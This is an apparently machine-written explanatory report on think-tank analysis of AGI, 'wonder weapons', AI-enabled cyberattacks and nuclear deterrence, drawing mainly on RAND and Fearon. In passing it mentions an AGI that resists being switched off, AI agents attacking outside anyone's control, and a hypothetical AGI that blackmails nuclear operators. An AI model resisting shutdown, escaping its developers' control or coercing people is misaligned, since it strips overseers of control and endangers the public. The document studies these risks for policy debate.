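# What think tanks say about AGI, wonder weapons and military dominance over nuclear powers

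## What would it mean for AGI to defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Since the start of 2025, American national-security research organisations have published a series of papers on how the military balance would change if one country, most likely the United States or China, built it first. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Since the late 1950s, the prospect of nuclear retaliation has limited what the strongest states could do to one another, even when one was much richer or more technologically advanced. Much of the debate about AGI and military dominance is about whether that limit would hold.

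### The terms

The organisations define AGI in similar words but set different thresholds for it. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation, describes it as human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), refers only to human levels of performance. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (2025), another RAND publication, by Negele, Juijn and colleagues, requires only that a system match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a Special Competitive Studies Project memo to the incoming president, divides AGI into levels, forecasting the next level within the year and "virtuoso" levels later. "The first country to get AGI" could therefore mean a country whose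 system can do most office work competently, or one whose system is better than any human at designing weapons.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can define it usefully. In an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more of a placeholder than a definition, and proposes asking what such a system could not do. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's language models to superintelligence so that his argument applies to the whole range.

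A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 with the former White House official Nikita Lalwani, complained there that the phrase is underspecified and conflates several things. He is right, and distinguishing them requires some nuclear strategy.

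### Why a weak state can hold off a strong one

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Attacking a state that has it is suicidal, and having more warheads than that state does little to change this. The capability depends on survivability, the likelihood that enough weapons, and the means to order their use, remain after the attack. To make its forces survivable, the United States keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and it also has bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, which Winter-Levy points out would be politically unacceptable in the United States.

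Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army, rather than because of the size of their explosions. Before 1945, a country's safety from invasion depended on its soldiers, tanks and aircraft, and ultimately on its population, economy and allies.

Fearon uses North Korea to argue that even a far stronger state can't safely defeat a nuclear-armed one. South Korea has more than twice as many people as the North, the United States about 14 times as many and China about 50 times as many, and all three have far larger economies. Before nuclear weapons, a state like North Korea would have been close to helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but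 still cannot safely invade and depose the Kim government, as long as the North would have some nuclear weapons left to retaliate with. American superiority also hasn't given Washington any noticeable ability to make Kim Jong Un stop building nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy draws the same lesson, putting the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over the North at about a thousandfold.

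Conventional missiles also help protect North Korea, since Seoul is close enough to the border for a barrage to do the city terrible harm, as Fearon notes. Even so, if a thousandfold economic lead does not give control over a small nuclear state, the extra growth that AGI might bring would not obviously give control over China or Russia.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons turn conflict between their owners from a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill, into an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, or even limited nuclear damage, and the side that cares more about the prize may outbid the stronger one. Kim plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. Fearon does not claim that nuclear war has become impossible, and the bidding could still lead to it over Taiwan or Kashmir.

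All of this assumes that the weaker side can still retaliate. North Korea shows that wealth and conventional strength achieve little against a state with a working second-strike capability, but it is no guide to what would happen if a new technology removed that capability.

### Three ways around retaliation

Lalwani lists three ways in which a state could escape retaliation.

AGI could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival uses them. Strategists call this a disarming or "splendid" first strike. The attacker has to find the rival's submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers and hit them all at nearly the same time, because the rival can retaliate with whatever survives.

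AGI could leave the weapons intact and disable nuclear command and control: the people, sensors, computers and communications through which leaders decide on and order nuclear use. According to Lalwani, the United States has more than 150 separate systems for this, including infrared satellites that watch for launches, ground radars, command posts and radio links to the forces. The Air Force alone owns over 100 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. A cyberattack would mostly work this way. Fearon cautions that cutting communications works only for a time, so an attacker who wanted to end the threat would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government.

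Or it could intercept the weapons its rival launches. Land-based missiles fly between the United States and Russia or China in under 30 minutes, at around 20 times the speed of sound, and can travel with decoys. A complete defence would also have to stop weapons that do not arrive by missile, such as a nuclear torpedo or a nuclear device smuggled into a port.

Fearon sorts the same possibilities into two categories, a disarming strike (with cyberattack as one means) and a near-perfect defence. Lalwani's version makes it easier to see how the methods could work together. A cyberattack that delays the order to retaliate gives the attacker more time to hunt launchers, and a first strike that destroys some of the missiles leaves fewer for a missile shield to stop. AGI might help with each method, by sifting sensor data, finding flaws in software or designing better interceptors, but Fearon, Lalwani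 and Winter-Levy all doubt that it would help enough.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that AGI would let a country "defeat" or "dominate" a nuclear power may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

The mildest claim is that AGI would win a conventional war. Fearon accepts much of this. He expects better targeting and deeper cyber penetration of military systems, and compares the likely gains to those that drones gave Azerbaijan when it conquered Nagorno-Karabakh. But he thinks that against a nuclear power, such gains would win only territory the loser does not regard as vital, because a state losing on the battlefield can still raise the nuclear risk.

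A second claim is that AGI would disarm the rival. The result would depend on how many weapons survived. If a country has 300 missiles and an attacker destroys 90 percent of them, 30 remain. If the attacker instead has a 99 percent chance of destroying each missile, and the chances are independent, the probability that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Real attacks would not be this simple, but the calculation shows why an attacker could do very well against individual targets and still be far from disarming its opponent. Submarines make the problem worse, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads by Winter-Levy's figures.

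A state with a perfect shield would be safe from retaliation without having disarmed its rival, while a state that had destroyed most of its rival's arsenal might still not be safe. Nuclear specialists have long disagreed about how much safety is enough. According to Winter-Levy, the prevailing view in universities is that if a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through, the damage would be so great that winning would mean little. The competing view, "damage limitation", has long been American policy. Its supporters see a real difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and some think that the ability to limit damage makes American threats more believable. An AI system that improved a first strike from poor to fairly good would change nothing important on the academic view, but quite a lot on the damage-limitation view. Engineering results can't settle which view is right,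 because how much damage a government will accept is a political judgement.

The most ambitious claim is that AGI would let its owner coerce the rival. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a defender unable to retaliate would be at the aggressor's mercy. Lalwani and Winter-Levy are less sure that power would follow so directly. A president would have to trust an untested system to have found every weapon, and then be willing to act on it. They also point out that the United States did not use its years of nuclear monopoly to dictate terms, and that it lost to far weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

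The nuclear monopoly is a better precedent than Vietnam or Afghanistan. Those wars show that a superpower can fail to control a country it can bomb at will, but they are little guide to how a government would answer a threat to destroy it. The monopoly lasted only four years, however, and a government that expected its lead to close might choose differently next time. Coercion also comes in degrees. States already press nuclear-armed rivals over tariffs or disputed reefs without disarming them. Nuclear weapons limit such pressure, roughly at the point where the target's territory or the survival of its government is at stake.

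### Who is writing, and in what form

RAND is a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank that has worked on nuclear strategy since the early Cold War. Its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, started in December 2023 and now called the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, has run hundreds of crisis simulations. Its funders include Open Philanthropy and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who both also back AI safety research. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

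The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank specialising in defence and foreign policy. It takes no institutional positions, and its publications give only their authors' views. Before its 2026 study of AGI, CNAS (2025) published a report by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl and two colleagues on how AI and China's growing arsenal together affect nuclear stability.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington, works on AI in several programmes. Its *Wadhwani AI Center* briefs officials and testifies to Congress on AI policy. A separate nuclear project produced CSIS (2025), a collection of papers by different authors, several of which cover AI in nuclear decision-making and command.

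The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) grew out of a commission on AI and national security that Congress set up under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. It is the most openly prescriptive of the four. Its *Cover Letter from the CEO*, which introduces its memos to the new administration, expresses hope for another "American century".

How firmly an institution backs a claim depends on the kind of document it appears in. RAND's research reports have its firmest backing, since RAND states that they all undergo rigorous peer review, but some of them are accounts of exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions in which participants advised an imaginary president about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. A companion *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four sessions about a cyberattack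 by AI agents outside anyone's control. Each session lasts two hours and has ten to 16 participants. Peer reviewers can vouch for the record and analysis of what the participants said, but their approval does not make the participants right about AGI.

RAND also publishes looser papers called "expert insights", or perspectives. It describes the series as presenting perspectives on timely policy issues and does not mention peer review in that description, though it says its research products in general go through quality assurance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is in this series. So is the February 2025 paper in which Mitre and Predd set out the idea of a "wonder weapon", a suddenly emerging AGI capability that gives its first owner a decisive military advantage.

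RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned Fearon's essay along with four others and let each author choose a definition of AGI. The editors corrected spelling and edited lightly for consistency, but otherwise printed the papers "as submitted". Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence is safe from AGI is therefore his own and not a RAND finding. Two other contributors worry that a state could strike first merely because it feared that AGI would undermine deterrence.

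Testimony also gives the witness's personal opinions. Mitre (2025) discussed wonder weapons in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. According to a footnote on the first page, the opinions are his alone, and the next footnote adds that testimony "is not a research publication". Posts on the RAND team's Substack newsletter are even more provisional. Mitre and Predd call the newsletter an experiment and a complement to their longer research.

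The other organisations' papers need similar care. The 2026 CNAS report is long and footnoted, but its method is what CNAS calls "informed speculation". It assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and reasons from there. The Special Competitive Studies Project memo is six pages long and mostly recommendations. Its closing assurance that the United States "can secure dominance for the next century" is a case for spending money and appointing people, and the memo was not meant to test whether a nuclear-armed China could prevent that dominance.

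## What did RAND mean by a "wonder weapon"?

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd set out the idea in a February 2025 RAND paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. On 25 March Mitre gave the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee a condensed version under the same title. He heads RAND's work on global and emerging risks and previously spent more than a decade in the Department of Defense, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy.

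Mitre and Predd use "wonder weapon" to mean something that would decide a contest. German propaganda also promised wonder weapons (*Wunderwaffen*) in the last years of the Second World War, but the rockets and jet aircraft that arrived under that name did not save Germany, though they were real technical advances.

### One problem among five

In Mitre's testimony, the five problems are:

1. AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive wonder weapon.
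2. AGI might cause a systemic shift in what national power consists of, and so in which countries have it.
3. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes nonexperts through the steps of making dangerous weapons, such as virulent malware.
4. An AGI might gain enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, possibly one that resists being switched off.
5. The race to build AGI might itself produce a period of instability, and even a war.

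Only the first depends on a single weapon and a sudden lead, and the second almost contradicts it. Citing Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Mitre tells the senators that the ability to adopt a new technology has historically mattered more than making the breakthrough first. If AGI follows that pattern, a country could build it first and still fall behind a rival whose armed forces use it better.

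The second problem may also matter more for nuclear weapons than the first. Mitre lists the contest between "hiders" and "finders" among the things that widespread military use of AGI could upset. Missile submarines and mobile launchers survive by hiding, and better sensors and analysis could gradually make them easier to find, without a wonder weapon. Mitre doesn't make this connection to nuclear weapons himself. Fearon, writing in the collection that Mitre and Predd helped to edit, rejects the idea that either of the first two problems threatens nuclear deterrence.

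The third and fourth problems would remain even if the United States won the race, because an American wonder weapon would not protect against an amateur with a capable AI tutor or a system that has escaped its developer's control. The fifth problem could arise even if no wonder weapon ever existed. Mitre warns that what governments believe about AGI, including whether getting it first would bring an advantage, could become as critical as the technology. A government might therefore attack because it wrongly believes its rival will get a wonder weapon.

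### The cyber example

Mitre opened his testimony by asking what the US government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. He thought such a model could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

RAND's example of a wonder weapon is an AGI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyberdefences that its owner can carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", one that "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike".

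Mitre borrows "splendid" from nuclear strategy, but he applies it to a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate with cyber weapons. The victim would still have its army, its conventional missiles and, if it is a nuclear power, its warheads. Such an attack might conceivably also reach the computers that control those warheads, but Mitre doesn't claim this. The word "nuclear" occurs once in the body of his testimony, where he compares the pursuit of AGI to the nuclear arms race.

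The consequences he lists are also more limited than the word "decisive" suggests. Such an advantage "could disrupt the military balance of power in key theaters", create proliferation risks and speed up the race. A theatre is a region where armed forces might fight, such as the western Pacific. Upsetting the balance there might decide who controls Taiwan, but that is much less than being able to dictate terms to Beijing. Mitre doesn't spell out the proliferation risks, but one is presumably that thieves can copy software, whereas a country that wants a nuclear bomb has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium.

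Mitre argues that AGI is plausible and its possible consequences grave enough that the national security community should plan for it. He describes five problems, opening each description with "might" or "could", and attaches no probability to any of them. He also leaves open how long a first-mover advantage would last. The one exception to this caution is his statement that "Our work has revealed that AGI presents five hard national security problems", which sounds like a research finding.

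Some of this care was lost when the example was repeated elsewhere. Mitre's video summary for RAND keeps the phrase "splendid first cyber strike" but omits the words about disabling a retaliatory cyberstrike. A viewer who knows the nuclear meaning of "splendid" could easily think he is describing a disarming strike. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Rand Corporation was warning lawmakers "they need to prepare for the sudden emergence" of AI wonder weapons in cyberspace. The newspaper later quoted Mitre's "might", but its opening turned a possibility into something close to a forecast and attributed to RAND opinions that Mitre had offered as his own.

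It is still unclear whether an AGI could carry out the attack. A paper in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that cyberattacks have never disabled an adversary's society in the way people once feared, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reasons to try.

### Planners, autonomous weapons and fog machines

In June 2025 Mitre spoke at a seminar series for the US defence community. He compared AGI to a team of geniuses working together, and said that a wonder weapon could take many forms, including advanced cyber capabilities and tools that accurately predict how complex scenarios will turn out. He added that no such prediction tools existed yet.

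A prediction tool is a wonder weapon only in a loose sense, since it destroys nothing. A commander could use it to test thousands of plans against a simulated enemy and choose the one that succeeds most often, much as a chess program searches through moves. But unlike a chess player, who sees the whole board, a military planner has to guess where the enemy's forces are, how well they work and what their commanders will decide. Making the tool more intelligent would not automatically supply those facts.

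Suppose the tool worked anyway, and could tell an American president exactly how much nuclear risk China's leaders would accept before backing down. In Fearon's auction, that is like knowing the other bidder's limit. The president could avoid bidding too high, or bidding at all when China was bound to outbid him. But knowing the limit would not lower it, so China would still win if it cared more about the prize.

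Secondary accounts of the February paper list advanced autonomous weapons and "fog-of-war machines" as two more examples. Neither appears in Mitre's Senate testimony. "Fog of war" is the traditional term for a commander's uncertainty about what is happening in a battle. A fog-of-war machine would presumably increase one side's uncertainty by feeding that side false or contradictory information until it could no longer trust its own picture of the fighting.

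If a nuclear power's leaders distrust their sensors, they may hesitate, as an attacker would want. But they may also conclude that someone is blinding them to prepare for a first strike, and use their nuclear weapons while they can.

The four examples also fit "sudden emergence" to different degrees. A cyber tool or a planning tool is mostly software, so a country might have it within days of finishing a new model. But a country has to build autonomous weapons in large numbers, which takes factories, materials and time, and gives a rival something to notice and copy. AGI might greatly shorten the design work, but a decisive fleet of drones would probably still take months or years to build. If so, autonomous weapons belong with Mitre's second problem as much as with his first.

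### Fission, and the letter to Roosevelt

Mitre and Predd's February paper compares AI with nuclear fission. Scientists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium might make a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb possible. In Mitre and Predd's view, physicists had a clear technical path from the discovery of fission to a weapon. By the time the United States started the Manhattan Project, its government knew what weapon it was trying to build and what that weapon would do.

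Mitre and Predd argue that AI has had no such moment. Its recent advances are impressive, but nobody can trace a path from them to a particular weapon, or say with confidence what the next generation of models will be able to do. People often compare AGI to the atom bomb to argue that America must get it first, while Mitre and Predd use the comparison to point out this gap in the argument.

The contrast is slightly too neat, because in 1939 the president was also being asked to take an uncertain possibility seriously. Einstein's letter called the bomb "conceivable" but "much less certain" than the chain reaction itself, and said it might prove too heavy for an aircraft to carry. The path to a bomb became much clearer in 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that it might need only kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235, where others had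 been thinking in tons.

Even so, Mitre and Predd are right that the two kinds of uncertainty differ. In 1939 physicists knew the mechanism, and roughly how much energy each splitting atom released. They didn't yet know quantities that they could measure or calculate, such as how much uranium a bomb would need. With AGI, no one knows the mechanism. It may turn out to be true that a very intelligent system will think of something, but no one can test that idea with a calculation like Frisch and Peierls's. The cyber example comes closest to having a mechanism, because finding flaws in software is a definite task on which people can measure a model's progress. There is almost no account of how the fog-of-war machine would work.

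The difference also affects intelligence gathering and weapons development. A government that wanted to know whether Germany was building a bomb could look for uranium purchases, heavy water and missing physicists, but a government today does not know which signs would show that a rival is close to an AGI wonder weapon. The Manhattan Project could organise its factories around uranium-235 and plutonium. A "Manhattan Project for AGI" could aim at AGI itself, but it would have to find out afterwards whether AGI led to a weapon.

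Mitre's advice to the government in the RAND video follows fairly directly from this. Officials should first learn what the current technology can do, because private companies, not the government, are developing it. They should then look for military uses, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", by giving operators enough computing power and suitable networks and letting them experiment. Finding out whether a pathway exists in this way costs far less than assuming that one does. Officials should also plan for contingencies such as losing control of an AI system or finding that China has pulled ahead.

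### Testing a strategy against the list

Mitre closed his testimony by offering the five problems as a "rubric" for judging how well the next National Defense Strategy dealt with the possible arrival of AGI. Policymakers can use it to check what a proposed strategy would do about each problem. It is mainly useful for exposing trade-offs because, as Mitre stressed in his June talk, progress on one problem can make another worse.

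A crash programme to reach AGI first would help with the problem of wonder weapons, if they are possible, by lowering the chance that China gets one first. It may do nothing for the second problem, since an army does not learn to use a technology just because it is developed quickly. It would probably worsen the fourth problem, by leaving developers less time to check that they can control their systems, and the fifth, by alarming rivals.

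An agreement to slow down has nearly the opposite effects. It eases the race and gives safety researchers time, but if one side cheats and builds a wonder weapon, the side that kept its word is exposed to it. Releasing powerful models freely would help allied armed forces adopt them, but it would also help the nonexperts described in the third problem. Mitre's suggestion that the government look for pathways to a wonder weapon has a drawback too. The search reduces the risk of surprise, but if Beijing learns of it, Beijing will have new reason to suspect that Washington is after a decisive advantage.

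The rubric does not assign weights to the problems. Two analysts could fill it in identically and still recommend opposite strategies because one puts the chance of a wonder weapon at 1 percent and the other at 30 percent. RAND has not settled this internally, and Mitre and Predd describe their initiative as "fueled by debate and disagreement". They do insist that AGI is a technically credible possibility, and write that assuming otherwise would risk leaving the United States "intellectually bankrupt" on the day it arrived.

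Predd has since worked on the disagreement directly. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies. One of their goals is an international security architecture that keeps competing states reasonably stable.

Another answer is to avoid planning around only one of the five problems. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a long RAND paper on superintelligence recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, which means spending money now to keep options open while so much is unknown. The strategy includes investment in AI safety, tools for monitoring the most advanced systems at home and abroad, reform of the security agencies and emergency plans for crises. These measures would help at least partly with most of the five problems. The drawback is that a president would still have to decide when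 to use one of the options, and would have little time to do so if a wonder weapon emerged suddenly.

### Wonder weapons between Washington and Beijing

RAND's follow-up paper on conflict, competition and cooperation applies the five problems to the United States and China. According to RAND's summary, the risk of conflict could rise if either country achieves AGI, but AGI could also give both governments reasons to cooperate. At least some cooperation would probably leave both sides better placed to avoid outcomes neither wants. It is unlikely to happen by itself, so the paper calls for deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomacy.

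The two governments have the strongest reasons to cooperate when the danger comes from a third party. Neither gains when an amateur makes virulent malware or an AI system escapes everyone's control. Wonder weapons are the hardest of the five problems to cooperate on, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Each government has reason to want the weapon first, to hide its progress, and to suspect the other of hiding progress too. Both still have an interest in avoiding a war over a weapon that may never exist.

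RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives a more formal treatment. It starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard model in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both betray, but each does better individually by betraying the other. Here mutual cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. The paper then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable.

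The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition is the usual remedy for a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who expects to meet the same opponent again has to worry about punishment. An example with invented numbers shows how a wonder weapon weakens this remedy. Suppose each country scores 3 points a year when both cooperate and 1 when both sabotage, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival scores 4 that year. If each side answers betrayal with permanent sabotage, cooperation can last as long as both value next year's points at least a third as much as this year's, since (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

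If betrayal also brings a one-in-twenty chance of a wonder weapon worth 100 points, its expected reward rises from 4 to 9, and the threshold rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or three quarters. Governments would have to be much more patient for cooperation to survive, even though the weapon would fail to appear 19 times out of 20. If the weapon were decisive, cooperation would be even harder to sustain, because the loser could not punish the betrayal.

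A model like this takes the wonder weapon as given, so it is not evidence that AGI could produce one. It shows why a capability that Mitre qualifies with "might" could still affect how two governments behave. The obvious remedy is for each government to reassure the other that no such weapon is coming. Arms-control inspectors can provide similar reassurance about nuclear weapons by counting missiles and measuring enriched uranium. But nobody knows how a wonder weapon would be built, so the two governments would first have to agree on what inspectors should look for.

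## Could a cyberattack be the decisive weapon?

RAND's leading example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to respond with cyberattacks. Whether such an attack would decide a conflict depends on what else it disabled. It might also disrupt the networks a country uses to command its conventional forces, or stop its leaders from ordering nuclear retaliation. But being able to disable a rival's hackers is weak evidence that an attacker could also disable its nuclear command.

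### From cyber forces to nuclear retaliation

A country's cyber forces consist mostly of people, the programs they have written and the access they have already gained to foreign networks. A team that loses its office network can work from rented computers abroad, and a program it planted in a rival's power grid may still be there after its own headquarters is knocked offline. To succeed "completely", as in Mitre's example, the attacker would have to find nearly all of these or make them useless. The second looks more promising, because an AGI that could find flaws in the enemy's software could also find them in the attacker's, and an attacker that had repaired its own networks first would have less to fear from whatever the enemy had left.

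An attack on conventional command doesn't have to disable as much of its target, but its timing matters more. A one-day failure of military networks would mostly cause embarrassment in peacetime, but it could matter a great deal while an invasion fleet is crossing the Taiwan Strait. The attacker would have to get into many separate systems, stay unnoticed and bring them down together as the operation began.

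Fearon, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, takes the use of cyberattacks to support conventional operations more seriously than a disarming cyberattack. An AGI that rooted out enemy intrusions while disabling the enemy's own sensors and communications "could greatly empower conventional operations, at least in the short run". He doesn't know whether this is realistic, or whether the victim would notice beforehand. If both sides had similar tools, he thinks the effect might even be mildly calming, because commanders who can't tell whether the enemy is inside their systems have reason to doubt that any complicated operation will work.

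To prevent nuclear retaliation, the attacker would have to block every route by which an order could reach a usable weapon, and keep those routes blocked until it had disabled the weapons themselves. It would also need to know beforehand that this would work.

Cyberattacks have one advantage over missiles. An attack on one software flaw may disable many systems that share it, whereas a missile that destroys one silo does nothing to the next. Suppose a country has ten channels for sending a launch order, and an attacker has an 80 percent chance of disabling each. If the channels fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If they all depend on the same faulty component, it could be as high as 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a defender may gain more by making the channels different than by adding an eleventh of the same kind.

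Past cyber operations have fallen well short of such ambitions. In the RAND expert-insights paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) says this is because attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work within complex secrecy rules and assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. He argues that AI will significantly expand what cyber operations can achieve, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

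A million extra programmers would help most where an attack takes a lot of work, such as breaking into hundreds of logistics and communications networks. They would help less against nuclear command, where the main obstacle is predicting whether an attack would succeed. They could build a better simulation of a rival's command system, but they could not rehearse on the real one without risking discovery.

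### Danzig's perishable advantage

Richard Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton and sits on RAND's board, wrote the 2025 RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and National Security*. He explained its argument that July in a ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. AI automates both the attack and the defence of software, and specialists disagree about which will gain more. Danzig thinks speed matters either way, because there is "a first-mover advantage that's significant but perishable".

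Danzig described two ways to use the lead. A country can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them, or it can hide exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in an opponent's software and threaten to use them as a deterrent. Both lose value with time. The paper's conclusion, as his interviewer quoted it, is that "Time eventually levels the field as those who do not adapt die." Danzig mentioned DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese model families, as examples of how quickly others follow, and a rival with a similar model can find and fix the same flaws. A hidden exploit may also be lost when the opponent replaces the software for an unrelated reason.

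This is a long way from a decisive weapon. Danzig told ChinaTalk that AI would not end battles over cybersecurity, and called it a new form of armament that would keep evolving. He is sceptical of AGI as a concept and prefers to call AI "spiky", meaning it advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. He thinks officials who expect AGI to change everything use that expectation as an excuse to put off what they could do with existing models.

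His main complaint is about the Pentagon. American companies build the leading models, but they are poorly integrated with the national security establishment. The armed forces have separate services for land, sea, air and space but none for cyber, so he thinks cyber gets too little weight in budgets and promotions. A six-month lead in technology would be useless if the United States took a year longer than China to adopt it.

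A short-lived cyber lead could still be decisive if the country that held it used it to do something hard to reverse, such as seizing an island while the defender's communications were down. A nuclear-armed defender could still threaten to escalate. Leaders who expected their cyber advantage to disappear would also have a reason to use it early, which could make a brief lead more dangerous in a crisis than a lasting one. Danzig adds that a government hit by an AI-run cyberattack may be unable to tell whether it was deliberate, a malfunction or the software equivalent of a laboratory leak.

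### The surge in software flaws

Since Danzig gave that interview, AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that people find in software. The standard public catalogue gives each known flaw a number, called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. A second tracker counted slightly fewer for 2026, and 48,150 for all of 2025.

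Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck credited Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing is the best-known effort of this kind, with only 442 of the entries, about half a percent. The rest came from many researchers and companies with their own tools, which suggests the ability would be hard to monopolise.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of these flaws, according to VulnCheck, and that share has stayed steady. Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the share was about 1 percent in July for flaws that AI discovered. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

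The low share of exploited flaws is only partly reassuring, because if it stays at 1.4 percent while the total rises from 48,150 to 100,222, the number of exploited flaws still rises from about 670 to about 1,400. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers, who evidently count more narrowly, also found an increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The catalogue also omits flaws that attackers have found and kept secret, which are the ones a government planning a surprise attack would most want.

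Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to rapid attacks on flaws that software makers had already disclosed and fixed. Attackers can learn from a published fix that there was a flaw and roughly where to look, and many users take weeks to install the fix. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to exploit flaws faster during this interval. So finding a flaw can leave defenders worse off until they have finished repairing it.

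Lawfare compares the present situation to a quarantine. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work, through Project Glasswing. Restricting access gives defenders a head start, but they can still waste it. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged company boards to act within months. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions*, which describes their appeal, calls the old routine of finding, disclosing and patching flaws over weeks and months "fundamentally broken". CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also recommends that businesses strengthen their defences within a few months if they can.

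AI may help attackers first and defenders later. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to gain in the near term, because AI shortens key stages of an attack. But it suggests that AI could later give defenders an advantage that attackers would find hard to match, because defenders can see inside their own networks. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* similarly forecasts a window of opportunity for attackers, followed by a lasting advantage for defenders. Both forecasts fit Danzig's idea of a valuable but perishable lead, at least for ordinary networks.

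The number of publicly catalogued security flaws (CVEs) is almost no evidence of how secure nuclear command is. The catalogue mainly covers products with many users, such as browsers, operating systems and network equipment. Governments keep much of their nuclear command equipment off public networks and do not publish its flaws. Some of it may contain commercial parts with known weaknesses, but outsiders cannot tell which parts, or whether an attacker could reach them. A flaw also counts as "exploited" if someone has used it against any machine, whereas an attacker trying to prevent retaliation has to disable particular systems at a particular time.

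### Protecting the order to retaliate

Fearon expects that a cyberattack could cut communications only for a time. It could also damage weapons and launchers, as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. He thinks this damage would probably be temporary too, although replacing the weapons could in principle take a long time. Even an hour without communications might be enough if the attacker's missiles were already on their way, so his argument is strongest against a cyberattack used alone.

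Fearon also expects defenders to respond. He writes that nuclear systems must already be air-gapped (disconnected from outside networks) to a significant degree, and that a greater threat from AGI would make it sensible to isolate them much more rigorously. Isolation can fail, however. The Stuxnet malware reached an Iranian plant that was isolated from the internet, probably on a removable drive. Isolation still slows intruders and makes them more dependent on people inside, but it also delays the defender's software repairs.

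Fearon considers an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run these systems. He admits that he isn't sure what anyone could do about that, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most serious problems. He compares such arguments to "Calvinball", a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. If a debater may give AGI any ability, no defence can work and the debate can't guide policy. This objection is fair for mind control, but bribery and blackmail are ordinary tools of espionage, and an AGI could make them more effective without godlike powers.

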